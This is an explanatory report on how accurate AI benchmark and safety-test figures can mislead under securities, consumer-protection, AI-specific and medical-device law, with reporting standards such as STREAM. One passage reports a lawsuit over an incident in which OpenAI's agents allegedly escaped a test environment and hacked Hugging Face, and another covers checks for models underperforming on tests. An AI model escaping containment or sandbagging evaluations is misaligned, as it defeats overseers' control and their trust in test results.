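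The departing customers matter most to the business, but the table has no information about customers or deleted files. Under *Macquarie*, that omission would not support a claim over the launch post. Item 303 would probably require the company to report the expected loss of revenue in the prospectus, and Section 11 allows claims over the omission of required facts. If the company also wrote in the launch post that customers "trust the model to work unsupervised", the same omission could make that statement a half-truth.

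A footnote giving the number of attempts would improve the company's position, particularly if it also gave the 75%. A note saying only "settings may vary" would help much less, because investors couldn't tell from it that the ranking had reversed.

Even a strong claim could fail for lack of evidence. In most federal securities class actions, investors can't demand a company's internal documents until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Those documents usually include records of how many attempts each model had and which version produced each score. Until then, investors would have to learn what the company left out from a former employee, an outside re-test or the company's own later disclosures.

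## When do accurate figures mislead customers in law?

A company can break consumer protection law with an accurate figure even if it never meant to mislead anyone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US enforcer, applies the ban on deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. It asks what reasonable customers would take from a message as a whole, and whether the company had evidence to support that impression.

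### The FTC's deception test

Under the FTC's (1983) policy statement on deception, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled.

The FTC decides what a message conveys by considering its "net impression", including the headline, charts and small print. If reasonable customers could understand an ad in two ways and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one. Accurate text may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A footnote may not be enough either, which could be a problem for caveats like OpenAI's footnote about its ARC-AGI-3 harness.

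Whether a figure is deceptive also depends on its audience. The FTC judges an ad for doctors by what doctors know. Engineers may understand that "cons@64" means 64 attempts at each problem, so a table with that label might be acceptable in a technical post but deceptive in an ad for the general public.

The FTC usually ignores obvious boasts, known as puffery, but the claims around a boast can make people take it seriously. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that the phrase was puffery. The FTC disagreed, because the phrase added weight to the company's other exaggerated claims. "The world's most intelligent model" might similarly not count as puffery if it appeared above a misleading benchmark table.

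### Evidence before the claim

A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, a duty that lawyers call substantiation. The amount of evidence depends on the claim, as Judge Srinivasan explained in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court decision about ads for pomegranate juice. The examples in this table are invented:

| Type of claim | Example | Evidence the company needs |
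|---|---|---|
| The product works | "Our model repairs most bugs" | A reasonable basis, which depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do and the ease of testing it |
| A specific test supports it | "Our model repaired 84% of 500 bugs" | The test result |
| Science has established it | "Tests prove our model is the best at software work" | Enough to satisfy experts in the field |

A benchmark table can count as a claim of scientific proof even without the word "prove". The FTC does not treat every mention of a study this way, but it may do so if the ad presents the results as convincing evidence that the product works.

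### The pomegranate juice studies

POM Wonderful and its owners spent more than $35 million on medical research into pomegranates, and POM advertised the results between 2003 and 2010. Three of the studies measured the thickness of patients' artery walls, a sign of plaque buildup:

| Lead researcher | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Aviram | 19 | Thickness fell by up to 30% with juice and rose by 9% without it |
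| Dean Ornish | 73 | No significant difference |
| Michael Davidson | 289 | No significant difference |

The two studies that found no benefit covered 362 of the 381 patients, or 95%. POM had both results by 2006, but in 2008 and 2009 it ran a $1 million campaign of 70 ads that featured Aviram's findings, including the 30% figure, and mentioned neither of the larger studies.

POM also reported results selectively within a single study. In a trial of the juice for erectile dysfunction, 53 men answered two questionnaires. On one, a single question that researchers had not validated, 47% reported an improvement with the juice and 32% with a placebo (p = 0.058, just short of the usual standard for significance). The other questionnaire was validated and showed no meaningful difference (p = 0.72). POM named both questionnaires in its press release but gave the result of only the first. It later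 advertised a "50% greater likelihood" of improvement. The rise from 32% to 47% is roughly 50% in relative terms, but it is a difference of 15 percentage points.

The FTC found 36 of POM's ads and promotional items false or misleading, and the court upheld its decision in 2015. Words such as "promising" and "preliminary" did not keep the ads from being misleading, because POM described the results themselves in wholly positive terms. The FTC said it might have decided differently if the ads had plainly stated that the evidence was inconclusive. The court also rejected POM's free speech argument, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading ads. But it relaxed one part of the FTC's order, requiring at least one randomized trial instead of two before POM could claim that its products treat or prevent a disease.

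A developer that advertised a win on one small benchmark and left out ties on two much larger ones would be in a similar position. But the FTC would have more trouble saying what evidence the developer needed. Medical experts testified that a claim to treat disease requires a randomized trial, while AI experts have no comparable standard for a claim such as "best at coding".

### Workado's 98%

The FTC has come closest to challenging a misleading benchmark score in its case against Workado. Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI model had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate, said it worked on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and GPT-4, and claimed to have trained it on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. For about a year, it charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

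According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, two students in Norway, not Workado, built the model behind Workado's tool. They made it for an undergraduate thesis and published it for anyone to use. They trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing, but Workado never tested the tool on such text.

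In its complaint, the FTC says that Workado based the 98.3% solely on the students' published results for academic text. It does not say what the model scored on that text or dispute that the score was genuine. The students, Sivesind and Winje, report 98.2% accuracy for this model on research abstracts in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, so Workado's figure was probably close to a real result. The FTC doesn't explain the 0.1-point difference, which is too small to matter.

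| Text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | Share of all texts classified correctly | 98.2% |
| Non-academic text | Share of all texts classified correctly (best result) | 74.5% |
| Non-academic text | Share of AI-written texts detected | 53.2% |

The students had published the weaker results too, so Workado could have found them in the same place as the stronger one.

The FTC simplified these numbers in its April 2025 press release. It said that the tool's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content was 53%, and its consumer protection director compared the tool to a coin toss. But the complaint defines accuracy as the share of all texts classified correctly, and the tool's best result on that measure was 74.5%, which is also far below 98%. If both results came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool recognized about 96% of the human texts (2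 × 74.5 − 53.2), whereas a coin toss would recognize half. The 53% is the right figure for a marketer who wants to know how often the tool will catch AI-written copy, a use that the complaint discusses.

The FTC approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025). The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The proposed version, described in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), also required Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. It was due to last 20 years and included no fine for the original ads, but each violation of a final order can cost a company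 up to $53,088.

Workado settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's argument. The case still shows that a company takes a risk if it advertises an accurate score from one kind of task as if it applied to another.

### Pieces and its hallucination rates

States have their own consumer laws. In September 2024 Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose AI software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. A hallucination is an incorrect or misleading statement by an AI model.

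The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) said the hallucination rates reported by Pieces were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. The state did not publish a rate of its own. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had reported its rate accurately. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company added that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products, and that it had spent years developing a system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries because no industry-wide system existed.

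That lack of a common definition makes the number hard to interpret, even if it is correct. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, about 54 of them would contain one. If it is 1 per 100,000 statements and each summary contains 50 statements, up to 1 in 2,000 summaries would contain one, or about 2,700 in total.

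Reviewers would also have to check many items to establish such a low rate. If they find no severe errors in a random sample of n items, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. To support a claim of less than 1 in 100,000, they would need to check about 300,000 items without finding a severe error.

If Pieces advertises a metric, the settlement requires it to disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result, as Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) explains. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that Pieces can instead have a third party substantiate its claims. Pieces must also tell customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses of its products. The state imposed no financial penalty, and Pieces says the agreement ends after five years. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the advertised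 rates were accurate.

### Microsoft's Copilot survey

The US advertising industry also reviews ads itself, through the National Advertising Division. The division hears complaints from competitors and opens some cases on its own, as it did with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. It can only recommend changes, but if a company refuses, the division may refer it to the FTC.

Microsoft advertised that 67%, 70% and 75% of users "say they are more productive" over 6, 10 and more than 10 weeks. The figures accurately reported the results of a survey of 885 business users. The National Advertising Division's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) still recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis. It reasoned that the exact percentages and periods made the claim sound like a measurement of productivity, even with the word "say", when the survey had measured only what people felt. Users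 may also have expected a productivity tool to make them productive, which could have biased their answers. An ad that quoted the fourfold productivity gain estimated by Anthropic's staff would face the same objection.

The rise from 67% to 75% could also mislead for a reason the decision doesn't discuss. If the three percentages came from different groups of people, those who found Copilot unhelpful may have stopped using it before the tenth week. The share of satisfied users would then rise even if nobody became more productive.

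The division accepted Microsoft's claim that Copilot could summarize "large amounts of data," although those ads did not mention limits on file size and length, because Microsoft's usage data showed that very few people reached the limits. But it recommended changes to the claim that Copilot works "seamlessly" across a customer's data, because users of its Business Chat feature had to copy text into Word or PowerPoint by hand. Microsoft disagreed with some of the findings but said it would follow the recommendations. The division did not rule on other figures that Microsoft had already withdrawn, including a claim that users finished everyday tasks 29% faster.

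### Lawsuits by competitors

A competitor can also sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false or misleading advertising. Courts usually presume that a literally false claim deceived people. To challenge a claim that is literally true but misleading, the competitor normally needs evidence of what customers understood, usually a survey.

Suppose 40% of people who see a benchmark table wrongly believe that both models had the same number of attempts, compared with 22% of a control group who see a clearly labeled version. The difference of 18 points is the table's estimated effect. Courts have often accepted 15% to 20% as enough to show that a claim misleads customers. Such a survey would also help researchers, because few studies directly test how people interpret benchmark results.

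The competitor must also show that the false impression would affect what people buy. Pizza Hut, for example, sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan alone was puffery but became misleading next to ads comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Papa John's still won because Pizza Hut had not proved that the message influenced customers. A rival AI developer might find this easier to prove if buyers had used the disputed scores to choose a model.

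### European and UK rules

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 explicitly covers factually correct information that misleads consumers through its "overall presentation", if this is likely to change a decision such as whether to buy. The rule applies to the results of product tests, which include benchmark scores. A company can also mislead by hiding important information or presenting it unclearly, and authorities can require the company to produce evidence for its factual claims.

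A French supermarket case shows how EU courts might treat unequal test settings. Carrefour ran television ads comparing its prices for 500 branded products with its rivals' prices. For Intermarché, it compared prices from its own very large stores with prices from Intermarché's smaller ones. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that such a comparison can be unlawful, even if every price is accurate, unless the ad itself clearly discloses the difference in store size. By the same reasoning, a developer that gave its own model 64 attempts and a rival's model only one should say so clearly beside the scores.

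The 2005 directive protects people who buy for private purposes. Companies that buy AI for their staff rely mainly on a separate EU directive on misleading and comparative advertising, which requires comparisons to be objective and to cover relevant, verifiable features.

In April 2025, the UK replaced its version of the consumer rules with part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The new law also covers a misleading overall presentation. It lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. The UK's advertising code requires companies to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them.

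### AI cases in 2026

US enforcement in 2026 has concentrated on false claims rather than accurate but misleading figures. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the FTC avoids restricting AI tools merely because people could misuse them but still pursues false claims about what they can do. In March the FTC reached a settlement, including an $18 million judgment, with Air AI, which it had accused of promising unrealistic earnings and misrepresenting its products' performance. In another case, three companies had advertised an AI service that they said targeted ads by listening to conversations through people's devices. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to anyone and consisted of reselling email lists. Neither case involved a selectively reported test result.

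The FTC's proposed policy statement of July 1, 2026, on accuracy in AI systems mainly concerns companies that steer a model's answers toward undisclosed goals, but it is also relevant to published scores. Under the proposal, a company could deceive customers by misrepresenting how likely wrong answers are, although a wrong answer is not necessarily deceptive in itself. A developer that advertised an error rate measured only on easy questions might be deceiving customers in this way.

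In a related case under EU-based consumer law, Italy's competition authority investigated whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had failed to warn users clearly enough about hallucinations. It closed the case in early 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings.

### How customer law differs from investor law

| | Investors (Rule 10b-5(b)) | Customers (FTC Act) | Competitors (Lanham Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
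| Must the company have acted knowingly or recklessly? | Yes | No | No |
| Whose understanding counts? | A reasonable investor's | That of a reasonable member of the target audience | The ad's actual audience, usually shown by a survey |
| Who can bring a case? | Investors who traded the shares, and the SEC | The FTC | Businesses that the ad harmed |
| What is the usual result? | Damages or SEC penalties | An order about future claims, sometimes with payments | An order to stop, and sometimes damages or the advertiser's profits |

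An honest mistake is therefore a much weaker defense in a case about misleading customers. The FTC would not need to disprove OpenAI's explanation that tired staff caused the errors in its GPT-5 charts. The agency called a company's motives for deceiving consumers "irrelevant" in its 2026 proposal, quoted in Mondaq's *FTC Takes Aim At AI Accuracy*. But the FTC can choose its cases, and it would have little reason to pursue a company over a chart it corrected quickly.

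Information published elsewhere also protects a company less when customers are misled than when investors are. The FTC considers whether customers had other sources, but a company can break the law by attracting them with a misleading ad even if they learn the truth before they buy. The National Advertising Division applied a similar rule to Microsoft, even though its business customers typically spent about nine months talking to its sales staff before buying.

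An advertiser's duty to have evidence for its claims can change the legal outcome even when the company hides nothing. In the invented IPO example, investors would probably lose a lawsuit over the developer's 3-point lead on long projects, even though the lead was within the margin of error. But if the developer advertised that its model "beats its closest rival on long projects", the FTC could argue that the developer had no reasonable basis for saying "beats".

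Customers may still get no money back, because the FTC Act gives them no right to sue. They would have to rely on state consumer laws, their contracts with the developer, or the FTC to obtain refunds.

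## What must developers disclose under AI laws?

Investor and consumer laws mostly apply to claims a company chooses to make, but newer AI laws require developers of the most powerful models to report on their safety tests.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | What the public sees | What officials see | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | At most a summary of the risk assessment | Detailed test results | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
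| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A transparency report | Little more than the public, except on risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on January 1, 2027 | A transparency report | As in California, unless the state adds rules | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| US medical device rules | In force for decades | A short summary of the device and its tests | The company's full application | Varies; officials can also refuse to clear the device |

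An invented example can test all four. A developer runs four tests of a dangerous skill and treats a score of 50% on any of them as a warning sign. Its model scores 30%, 35%, 40% and 62%. The developer publishes the first three scores and writes that the model "averaged 35%, well below our threshold of 50%". Every figure is accurate, but the missing score reverses the conclusion. Including it in the average wouldn't help readers much, because the average of all four scores is 42%, which is still below the threshold.

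### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, apply to models released since August 2, 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The European Commission can now request information, demand access to a model or order its recall. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The delays that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concern high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and do not change these dates.

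Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, a developer must keep technical documentation that covers how it tested the model and the results. It must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. Many open-source models are exempt from these requirements.

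Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain. According to the European Commission's transparency guidance (2025), Section 1 of the annex applies to all developers, while Section 2 applies only to those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Section 1 covers subjects such as the model's design, data and energy use, but has no detailed rules for reporting test scores. Section 2 requires evaluation results, the criteria and metrics behind them, the method for finding the model's limitations, and a description of any adversarial testing.

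According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

Neither article explains how to report a test fairly, but developers can turn to the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that the Commission published in July 2025. CSET says regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, while other companies must prove compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

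### Model reports under the EU Code

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to give the AI Office a report on each new systemic-risk model. Several of its rules deal directly with selective reporting:

| What the report must include | What this could expose |
|---|---|
| All evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks | A worrying test that the developer left out |
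| How the developer ran and scored each test, and how it elicited the model's abilities | Weak testing or a lenient scoring rule |
| Comparisons with human scores, other versions of the model and other test settings, where they apply | A convenient baseline |
| At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | Hand-picked examples |
| Why the developer considers the risk acceptable, and what would undermine that reasoning | A conclusion that no test result could have changed |

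The last requirement answers Stein-Perlman's main complaint about the 2025 reports.

Random samples let officials see whether the model was really trying. If a broken tool spoiled half of the attempts, five random samples would include at least one spoiled attempt 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Rarer problems are harder to find, but the AI Office can ask for more samples:

| Share of attempts with the problem | Chance of seeing it in 5 samples | Chance of seeing it in 50 samples |
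|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 39% |

The samples can't reveal a test that is missing from the report altogether.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code also requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and match what people trying to misuse the model could do. This could mean giving the model more computation, better tools or extra training. Developers may use less advanced methods only if those methods can conclusively rule out the risk.

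The rules on uncertainty are looser. Signatories must describe their uncertainty about how people will use the model and leave a safety margin in case their tests underestimated the model. The Code calls for rigorous tests that others could reproduce, but does not specifically require a confidence interval with every score.

In the invented example, leaving out the 62% would clearly break the Code if the test was relevant to a systemic risk. The Commission can also fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to an official request. Because this covers incomplete information as well as misleading information, officials would not have to prove that the three published scores gave a false impression.

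The public has much less protection, because signatories must publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details. The AI Office could therefore receive the 62% while everyone else reads only that the model was below its threshold. The system also depends on officials noticing omissions, since the developer first decides which results are relevant.

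### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires developers to disclose more to the public. It covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest rules apply to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law's text is in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

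A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

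A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must use the report to summarize their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information is enough. The law does not require developers to disclose the number of questions, the margin of error or the results of each test. It encourages but does not require them to follow industry best practices.

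SB 53 also bars developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers are also barred from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

This exception excuses an honest mistake only if it was also reasonable, which makes SB 53 stricter than Rule 10b-5 but more lenient than the FTC Act. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added the exception late in the process, when they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

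The invented report could break SB 53 in two ways. First, if the developer's framework promised to run all four tests and report the results, leaving one out would probably violate the framework, which a large developer must follow. The framework works a little like preregistration, though the developer can change it and must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. But a framework that promises only "appropriate testing" would leave the developer free to choose its tests after seeing the scores.

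The sentence about averaging 35% could also be a misleading statement if the four tests measured a skill relevant to catastrophic risk. The developer would have a reasonable defense if its engineers had found that the fourth test accepted wrong answers and had recorded this before the release, but a weaker one if they had looked for faults only after seeing the 62%.

Any of this would be difficult to prove, because the state doesn't automatically receive the full test results. Developers may remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must normally describe and justify what they removed, and keep the original for five years. But these rules don't cover tests the developer never included in the document.

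An employee might be the most likely person to expose a violation. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report their company to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe it broke the law.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that broke the ban would face no fine under this part of the law. The penalties are modest for large developers. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation would be $1 million, while a fine under EU law could reach $900 million.

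SB 53 also doesn't cover most of the misleading comparisons that developers publish, because they aren't statements about catastrophic risk. Examples include xAI's Grok 3 comparison and OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 table.

### Accusations against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" risk for hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behavior, which the company had not put in place.

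OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do so. The dispute shows how much SB 53 depends on how precisely each company writes its framework. Compliance also came to depend on OpenAI's own assessment of the model's independence, which outsiders could not fully check.

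California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the incident that its agents had already escaped.

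SB 53 could cover a false assurance about controlling dangerous models. But the state's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. At that rate, one defendant would need 400 violations to reach SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation. The unfair competition law is broader, however, because it covers misleading business practices whether or not they involve catastrophic risk.

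In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations, which concern OpenAI's assurances more than its test scores.

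### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act applies from January 1, 2027, so nobody can have violated it yet. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still listed that start date in November.

The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53. It defines catastrophic risk the same way, requires the same contents in a transparency report, and has the same ban on misleading statements, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Only large developers face its main fines, and members of the public can't sue under it.

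The invented report would therefore be treated much the same in New York, with a higher fine for repeat offenders. New York's act has no section protecting whistleblowers, which may make a missing test harder to discover.

But New York can strengthen its rules without passing another law. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could require developers to list every test in their risk assessments, with either the result or a reason for omitting the result. This would expose the missing score much more reliably than a general ban on misleading statements. It would apply only to risk assessments, so a developer could still choose flattering coding benchmarks.

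### Could federal law override the states?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the White House wants Congress to limit state AI laws. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that the White House's March proposal would stop states from regulating AI development. States could still enforce general fraud and consumer protection laws, so cases like California's unfair competition claim might still be possible even if federal law overrode SB 53.

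In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A new task force has since taken over that work, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Under the FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026, federal rules could also override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law when Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described the debate on December 2.

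The FRONTIER Act is the bill that matters most for test disclosure. As introduced in July, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

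If Congress passes the July version, it might block a New York rule requiring complete test results. The November version would probably allow the rule, although someone would have to decide whether a detailed reporting requirement makes a state law "more protective" than the federal one.

### Summaries of AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed AI medical devices since the 1990s. Most reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The company submits its evidence to the FDA and usually writes a public summary of its tests and conclusions. It can instead promise to provide information on request.

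A medical device submission to the FDA is subject to stricter rules than an AI developer's system card. The company must certify that the submission is truthful and omits no material fact. FDA reviewers can ask for more data or refuse to clear the device. A reviewer who knew the usual tests for such a device would have a good chance of noticing if the company left out one of four required tests.

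The public summaries contain much less. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, a 2025 audit in npj Digital Medicine, scored the summaries of 1,012 devices that the FDA had authorized by the end of 2024. Each summary could earn up to 17 points for how fully it described the AI model and its testing. The average score was 3.3. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. Scores rose by only about 0.9 points after the FDA and its foreign counterparts published principles for good practice in 2021.

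*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025), an audit of 691 devices cleared by July 2023, found similar gaps. The summaries left out the study design for 46.7% of devices, the size of the training sample for 53.3%, and patient demographics for 95.5%.

An accurate score can be misleading when demographic information is missing. Suppose a device detects a disease in 95% of 400 patients under 70 but only 70% of 100 older patients. Its overall detection rate is 90%. A hospital that mostly treats older people would expect the device to miss one case in ten, but it would miss nearly three in ten.

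Neither audit shows that the FDA lacked this information, because a company may have included it in the submission but left it out of the summary. The audits also can't show how many summaries mislead. A summary without any score is unhelpful to a doctor, but it doesn't make the device look better than it is, as a selected score can.

The law is stricter about a device's labeling, which includes its instructions and much of its promotional material. Labeling is misleading if it omits facts that are material in light of its claims. The FDA could object to a brochure that advertised the 90% detection rate without mentioning the much weaker result for older patients, even though the 90% figure was correct.

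In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance recommending that companies report results for different groups of patients, with confidence intervals. The guidance included a sample model card for the public summary. The hospital would see the 70% on a card like that, but FDA guidance is not binding, so a company could still publish only the overall figure.

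## Which reporting standards exist, and what would each catch?

The FDA's sample card is one of several attempts to set out what a fair report of test results should contain. Researchers and government bodies have written similar guidelines for AI models in general. Developers don't have to follow any of them, and each catches some kinds of misleading report better than others.

### Model cards

When Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, a central idea was that developers should report disaggregated results, meaning separate results for groups such as men and women or younger and older people, and for combinations of these groups. One sample card covered software that detects smiles in photographs. The software wrongly detected smiles on older men much more often than on other people.

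Many developers now publish model cards, but *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original format predates today's general-purpose models. That format doesn't tell developers to give the prompt and scoring rule behind each result, and it has no dedicated section for safety tests.

### STREAM

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a much more detailed standard after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and nonprofits. Version 1 covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological skills, though they think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as hacking. They planned to revise it, but Reed and colleagues still described version 1 as current in October 2025.

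The standard has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What score would suggest that the model has a dangerous skill |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions the model answered |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model took the test |
| Model performance | 3 | A confidence interval for the score |
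| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they scored |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

No single test has to meet all 28. Three of the grading criteria apply only to human graders and three only to AI graders. Three of the baseline criteria apply if the test has human scores, and the other two apply if it doesn't. A multiple-choice test with human scores uses neither kind of grader, so it has to meet 20.

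Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and a stricter requirement for a full point:

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | How many the model answered | If that was only part of the test, how many there were in total and how the developer chose them |
| Model version | Whether it was the released version, and which safeguards were on | If it was a different version, how its abilities compare with the released one's |
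| Threshold | Whether the test could give strong evidence of a dangerous skill or its absence | Which scores would count, why, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of test runs as well |

If the standard covered coding tests, OpenAI would have earned half a point for saying that it tested o3 on 477 problems. For a full point, it would have had to add that the benchmark has 500 and explain why it left out 23.

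Developers also have to report results under other important test conditions, or say that they didn't try any. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model scores 47.3% with standard settings and 52.6% with a better scaffold. With that scaffold plus higher limits and the best of five answers, it scores 63.7%. If the developer had set a warning threshold of 60%, a report with only the first score would suggest that the model was below the threshold, even though the third score is above it.

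All of this information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. STREAM measures how well a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if readers can see what is wrong with it.

STREAM also grades only the tests that appear in the report, so a developer that left out a test with a worrying result would lose no points unless the graders knew about it.

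The total score can also hide a serious gap. A report that fully met 22 of 23 criteria would score 96%, even if the one it missed was the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues therefore consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion.

### Evaluation Cards

Reuel and colleagues used the Evaluation Cards format to audit about 102,000 published results. They didn't want to give developers another form to fill in, so their software collects existing results and shows readers what is missing.

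Each score has an address with up to five levels. The researchers use the claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" as an example:

| Level | Meaning | GPT-5 example |
|---|---|---|
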